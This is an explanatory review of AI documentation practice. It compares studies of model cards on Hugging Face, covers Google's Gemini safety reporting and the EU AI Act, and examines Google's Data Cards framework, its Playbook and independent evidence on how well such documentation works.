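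Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether popular models have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in a card.

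Both findings can be right. Chae and colleagues looked only at the top 500, all of them popular, and counted words about safety and governance. Wu and colleagues compared a much wider range and measured features such as length and code, with no separate measure for limitations. Users may reward a card for helping them run the model, whether or not it explains where the model fails. Popular models may also have bigger teams with more time to write.

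In the study by Chae and colleagues, the amount of safety language depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Documentation for Meta and Google models tended to have more, and documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models less. This suggests that a company's own rules and habits influence documentation more than user demand does.

### Public criticism and legal duties

Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model. It published the six-page card in April 2025, three weeks after releasing a public preview. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". He pointed out that it lacked important safety results, such as the outcome of attempts to obtain instructions for biological weapons. He argued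 that Google either had not finished its tests or was withholding the results until full release. Google denied breaking its public commitments and promised a fuller report when the final version came out.

The longer report appeared in late June, according to Fortune (2025), and in August British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Zaldivar's latest dated work on documentation is from November 2022, before Google released any Gemini model, and nothing connects him to these decisions.

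Google has since published much more. It unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). On 13 October it published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, runs to more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outside organisations. Public criticism may have contributed to the change, as may the greater risks of a more capable model. A report of this length serves different readers from the one- or two-page card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

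The European Union has made some documentation compulsory through its AI Act. Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues analysed a draft of the law in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023). The draft required high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement, to have technical documentation, record-keeping and information for users. The researchers expected that most companies could assess their own compliance and that outside checks would be compulsory only in fields such as medical technology. To help developers collect the material as they worked, the researchers adapted model cards and Data Cards to the draft and added two cards, one for the intended application and one for the system's operation after release.

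The Act has since become law. Chae and colleagues note that its duty to disclose safety risks applies mainly to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and that a similar law in California sets the threshold at 10^26. Most models on Hugging Face are far smaller. The draft's high-risk rules, by contrast, depended on a system's purpose, so even a small model could have required documentation if a company used it to screen job applicants.

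## Writing dataset documentation while the dataset is made

Data Cards apply the idea of the model card to datasets. Knowledge about a dataset is often scattered across teams and years, so a developer who trains a model on it may not know how its makers chose or labelled the examples. The June 2020 post on TensorFlow included a promise of guidance on Data Cards, and Pushkarna and colleagues gave the full account in their conference paper two years later.

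"Data Cards: Purposeful and Transparent Dataset Documentation for Responsible AI" argues that documentation is a product with users, so its writers should find out who reads it and what those readers have to decide. It also argues that a team should write the card while it makes the dataset, rather than at the end, and give each question to the person best placed to answer it.

Pushkarna and colleagues call the people who make a dataset and its card "producers", and the people who read the card to make a decision "agents". Producers tended to imagine readers with deep technical knowledge and experience of similar datasets, but few actual readers fitted that description. Some were reviewers who would never use the data themselves. People in the team's studies complained that documents meant to provide transparency were opaque. When only experts can follow a card, other readers tend to leave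 the decision to them.

### How the team developed the format

The work took 24 months. Pushkarna and colleagues made 22 cards with 12 teams at Google, for datasets of images, text, tables, video and audio. They gathered recurring questions into a template with 31 themes, from funding to known biases. In a focus group, nine outside participants from fields such as law, policy and academic research marked up printed drafts. A survey of 191 Google employees measured which themes mattered most to people in different jobs, though the paper does not include the rankings. Thirty experts from 16 Google teams spent three days working out what they needed from documentation. They quickly gave examples of bad documentation but could not name a good one.

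In the later blog post, Pushkarna and Zaldivar counted fifteen teams that had used templates for transparency artifacts in general, so the higher figure may include teams that wrote only model cards or teams that joined later.

### Questions at three levels of detail

A Data Card is a grid. Each block has a title and an answer, and the answers in a row get more detailed from left to right, so readers can stop once they know enough. To fill a row, producers answer questions at three levels, which Pushkarna and colleagues name after optical instruments. They illustrate the levels with sensitive facts about people:

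- A telescope question gives an overview. Does the dataset contain sensitive human attributes? The producer ticks the ones that apply, such as race, gender, religion or disability.
- A periscope question asks for details of this particular dataset. For each attribute, did the team collect it on purpose, or can someone infer it from the rest of the data?
- A microscope question asks for reasons. Why does the dataset include these attributes, and how might that affect its use?

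Telescope questions are the easiest to answer and the least informative, but their answers can be used as search tags in a large collection of cards. Periscope answers let a reader judge quickly whether a dataset is suitable. Microscope questions are the hardest to answer because often only the dataset's producers know the answers, and they haven't written them down.

Pushkarna and colleagues recommend automating many periscope answers, such as statistical summaries, because software computes them more accurately than people type them. Microscope answers are difficult to automate, and readers strongly opposed automating any field that contains assumptions or reasons. But the two categories overlap. Pushkarna and colleagues' own periscope example includes whether the team meant to collect gender labels, which a program cannot determine by counting them.

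### Following a topic with OFTEn

The team devised OFTEn, a checklist for topics that matter throughout a dataset's life. It is named after five stages: origins, factuals, transformations, experience and "n=1", meaning a single example. Producers take one topic and ask who, what, when, where, why and how at each stage. The paper uses consent as its example, and the table gives shortened versions of some of the paper's questions.

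| Stage | What it covers | Questions about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Planning, sources and collection methods | Who set the terms, and when do they expire? |
| Factuals | Counts and other measurable properties | How many data points came with consent? |
| Transformations | Cleaning, filtering and labelling | What changes to the data do the terms allow? When can people withdraw? |
| Experience | Use in research or products | Who may use the data, and when must the team ask again? |
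| n=1 | Individual examples | What does the consent form look like? |

A card that recorded only "consent obtained" would answer part of the first row. Someone who wants to use the data for a new product several years later needs the fourth row. Teams can use OFTEn to come up with questions before they write a card, or to look for gaps afterwards.

### Rating a card

Each new card initially went to two reviewers who did not know the dataset. Their comments were often too vague for producers to act on. Pushkarna and colleagues therefore asked experts at Google how they judged datasets and documentation, which produced 98 concepts. They set aside 21 that concerned usability and user experience, and grouped the rest into five dimensions:

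- Accountability: did the producers take responsibility for the dataset and give reasons for their decisions?
- Utility: can readers tell whether the dataset suits their task?
- Quality: does the card explain how rigorous and complete the data are, in terms that many readers can follow?
- Impact: what good and bad results should readers expect from using it?
- Risk and recommendations: what are the known risks and limits, and what alternatives do readers have?

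Reviewers rate the card from "poor" to "outstanding" on each dimension, cite evidence and suggest improvements. One reviewer rated a card's utility as average because it explained how to get the data but not what the model being tested with it did. The producer could fix that by adding a short description of the model. Google Research's *Dimensions Rubric*, a worksheet for the same exercise, allows five minutes per dimension.

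Reviewers found it easier to give useful feedback this way, and several felt more confident in their judgements, though their confidence is weak evidence that the ratings are right. The paper does not report how often two reviewers agreed or whether people who read highly rated cards made better decisions.

### What went wrong in use

Producers often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template. This saved time, but it carried over the old card's errors and led to more inaccurate answers. Producers also reworded questions and deleted those they thought irrelevant. Some of the deleted questions turned out to matter, and nobody could recover them. The cards became inconsistent with one another, so making them match an updated template took a lot of work.

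Producers also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. Readers couldn't tell whether the question didn't apply, the team had never checked, or the company was keeping the answer secret. Workshop participants had told the researchers that a dataset's known unknowns mattered as much to their decisions as the known facts. Teams that wrote several cards gradually found more precise ways to express uncertainty.

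Part of the trouble was that the templates were Google Docs, which made collaboration easy but prevented the automation that producers often asked for. Starting earlier would not solve the copying problem, because a team can copy an old card just as easily at the start of a project.

### Two cards that came late

The paper describes two cards in detail, and its acknowledgements credit four colleagues with the cards and case studies. In the first case, a Google team had built a dataset for research on fairness in computer vision. It contained 30,000 images with 100,000 boxes marking people, and annotators had labelled each box with the person's perceived gender and age range. Internal reviewers checking the dataset against Google's AI Principles recommended a Data Card when the dataset was already finished. Its makers spent a few days gathering information from several documents, and Pushkarna,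 Zaldivar and Kjartansson commented on what readers would need.

The card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable, which led to questions about when annotators had used the label. High rates turned out to be fairly normal for such datasets. The paper attributes this one to small boxes, since 30% of all boxes covered less than 1% of the image. That can't be the full explanation, because even if all of those boxes had an unknown age, almost ten percentage points would remain unexplained. The producers added a section on box sizes, with charts, and wrote further questions for future image datasets.

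This case supports the claim about users, because the producers knew their data well but only an outside reader noticed that the figure needed explaining. The case is much weaker evidence for the claim about timing. The team wrote the card after the dataset was made, because reviewers recommended it during a formal check, rather than as part of its daily work.

In the second case, a team noticed that some models were using names to classify people's gender. Earlier training data had contained too few names that were uncommon in English or came from outside America. The team built a geographically diverse test dataset of Wikipedia biographies for language translation and spent about 20 hours on its card. Experts pointed out that gender was hard to determine from the data. The team then agreed to define perceived gender by the gendered words in each text, with the labels "masculine" and "feminine",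 plus "neutral" for biographies of groups. The card also gives the team's reasons for leaving out non-binary people. Work on the card made the team rethink parts of the dataset's design, which took extra time but, according to the paper, produced a more principled dataset.

This card was apparently also made late. In an April 2022 preprint, Pushkarna and colleagues wrote that the team produced it "after the dataset was created". The final version omits those words, but its discussion of the two cases still refers to creating cards "as a final step".

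Neither case shows what happens when a team writes the card from the start, so the argument for doing so rests on the drawbacks of waiting. Both teams felt that writing a card at the end added a lot of work. The language team noticed that some comments on its card were really about the dataset and would have been useful at the design stage. Producers generally found it easier to document a new dataset than an old version, often because people had forgotten the old version's details. These are good reasons to start early, but we still don't know whether an early card takes less work overall, because nobody compared teams that started early with teams that started late.

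### The Data Cards Playbook

The Data Cards Playbook is workshop material for teams that want to design their own cards. It has four modules. In Ask, a team decides what transparency means for its data, identifies its readers and builds a template. In Inspect, it tests the template for gaps. In Answer, it fills in the card, and in Audit, it evaluates the result before publication.

The November 2022 post gives a total of 33 activities. By January 2026, Google Research's *Activities* page listed 30. Of these, 19 belong to Ask and Inspect, so they come before anyone fills in a card. Teams can pick the ones they need, and 20 of the 30 take less than an hour.

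One Inspect activity, which Google Research's *Three Buckets* sets out, deals with automation. A team goes through its template with people who will read the card and sorts every question into one of three groups, with 20 minutes for each group:

- "Automate this!" is for answers that software can supply and that need no explanation. For the image dataset, this could include the number of boxes.
- "Augment this!" is for answers that software can supply but a person has to explain, such as the share of unknown ages.
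- "Write this!" is for answers that only a person can give, such as the reason for labelling age at all.

The team also writes guidelines for answering each question. If the makers of the image dataset had done this before labelling began, they would probably have had to explain when an annotator should choose "unknown".

Another worksheet, Google Research's *Your Data Card Brief*, asks teams to name three circumstances in which a card would be a "wasted investment". The question is useful in promotional material because some datasets may not justify the effort.

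The Playbook also draws on the 2021 FAccT workshops. The ACM FAccT programme describes a session in which small groups, each with a facilitator, worked on an invented case. They identified who had an interest in the dataset and what each of those people needed to know, then drafted the contents of a card. Next they put together a rough proposal, criticised its questions and planned how to get the answers.

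Google Research's *User Guide* advises teams to gather existing papers, code, emails and slides before answering the template's questions. Filling in a template can take a few hours, but teams should also leave time for two or three extra analyses and revisit the card about every six months. Much of this advice would suit a team whose dataset is already finished, so a team could follow the guide without adopting the paper's recommendation to write documentation while making the dataset.

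The best example of that habit is a data operations team at Google, which used an early version of the Ask activities to make its own template. According to Pushkarna and Zaldivar, the team used the template to take dataset requests from researchers, track the work, collect information from the labelling companies and manage approvals, until it handed the dataset over. The card was useful to the people making the dataset, so they had a reason to keep it up to date. But the post describes this team in one short paragraph and gives no figures on time, errors or the quality of the finished cards.

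Another Google group, working on health data, used the activities differently. Its members voted on documentation questions to rule out the standard ones and find the unusual ones that mattered for their decisions. They then added those questions to the records they already kept.

### Evidence from outside the team

Almost all the evidence in the paper comes from Google, the authors' employer. Google Research funded the work, Google's legal department helped review and approve the manuscript, and most of the people studied were Google staff. Pushkarna and colleagues call their evidence "qualitative and anecdotal" and say that measuring the value of Data Cards would require much wider adoption. They also report that some Google employees began writing cards without being told to, and that Hugging Face and the US military's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sought to adopt similar formats.

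*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) is the most relevant independent assessment. Winecoff and Bogen examined 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 studies of documentation in use. They classed only one of the frameworks, Data Cards, as having a study of practitioners in their normal working environment, and its creators ran that study themselves. Across all the frameworks, they found little direct evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI. The obstacles they list include weak incentives and a poor fit with existing workflows.

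Their review offers some support for each of the paper's claims. They agree that teams should document processes as they go, because the details can be very hard to reconstruct later. They also cite a 2021 study by Boyd, which found that practitioners with access to data documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to plan what to do about them. Other studies in the review found that many practitioners only skim documentation before asking for a meeting. For these readers, a card may be more useful for starting a conversation than as a complete record.

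Treating documentation as a product is also hard when its writers never meet its readers. According to Google Research's *Plan Your Narrative*, a Playbook worksheet, it often "isn't possible to get feedback from readers". The team behind the image dataset had no access to its users, although some reported finding the card useful.

Public dataset documentation outside Google has the gaps one would expect from the three question levels. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four websites, for *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023). Few had more than half of the recommended information on their download pages.

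| Information | Share of datasets that provide it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the dataset for | 95% |
| What each record contains | 92% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |

Descriptions of the contents were common, but the makers' decisions and warnings were often missing. Some of these details may appear in research papers, which Rondina and colleagues did not count. Website design also mattered, since summary statistics appeared for every dataset on Kaggle and OpenML but for none on Hugging Face. Building a field into a website's pages can apparently get it filled in for almost every dataset, at least when the answer is a number.

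More recent figures suggest that uploaders often leave even simple fields empty. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, of which 12.9% have a task tag and 10.2% have a language tag. Adding a task tag takes about as much effort as answering a telescope question. However, language doesn't apply to every dataset, and a dataset without tags may still have a written description.

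Researchers still cite Data Cards in 2026, mostly as an established format. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that writes model and data cards automatically, treats the two as parts of one documentation framework. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends Data Cards for "team-facing documentation", but its firmest rule is that an organisation should not admit any training dataset to its registry without a datasheet. The datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed, is an older format with a longer set of questions about a dataset.

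Pushkarna and colleagues suggested that agreed content standards could speed up adoption across the industry. Work has begun on a standard for documenting AI datasets and models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses a preliminary draft of it from September 2025, which includes a template for each.
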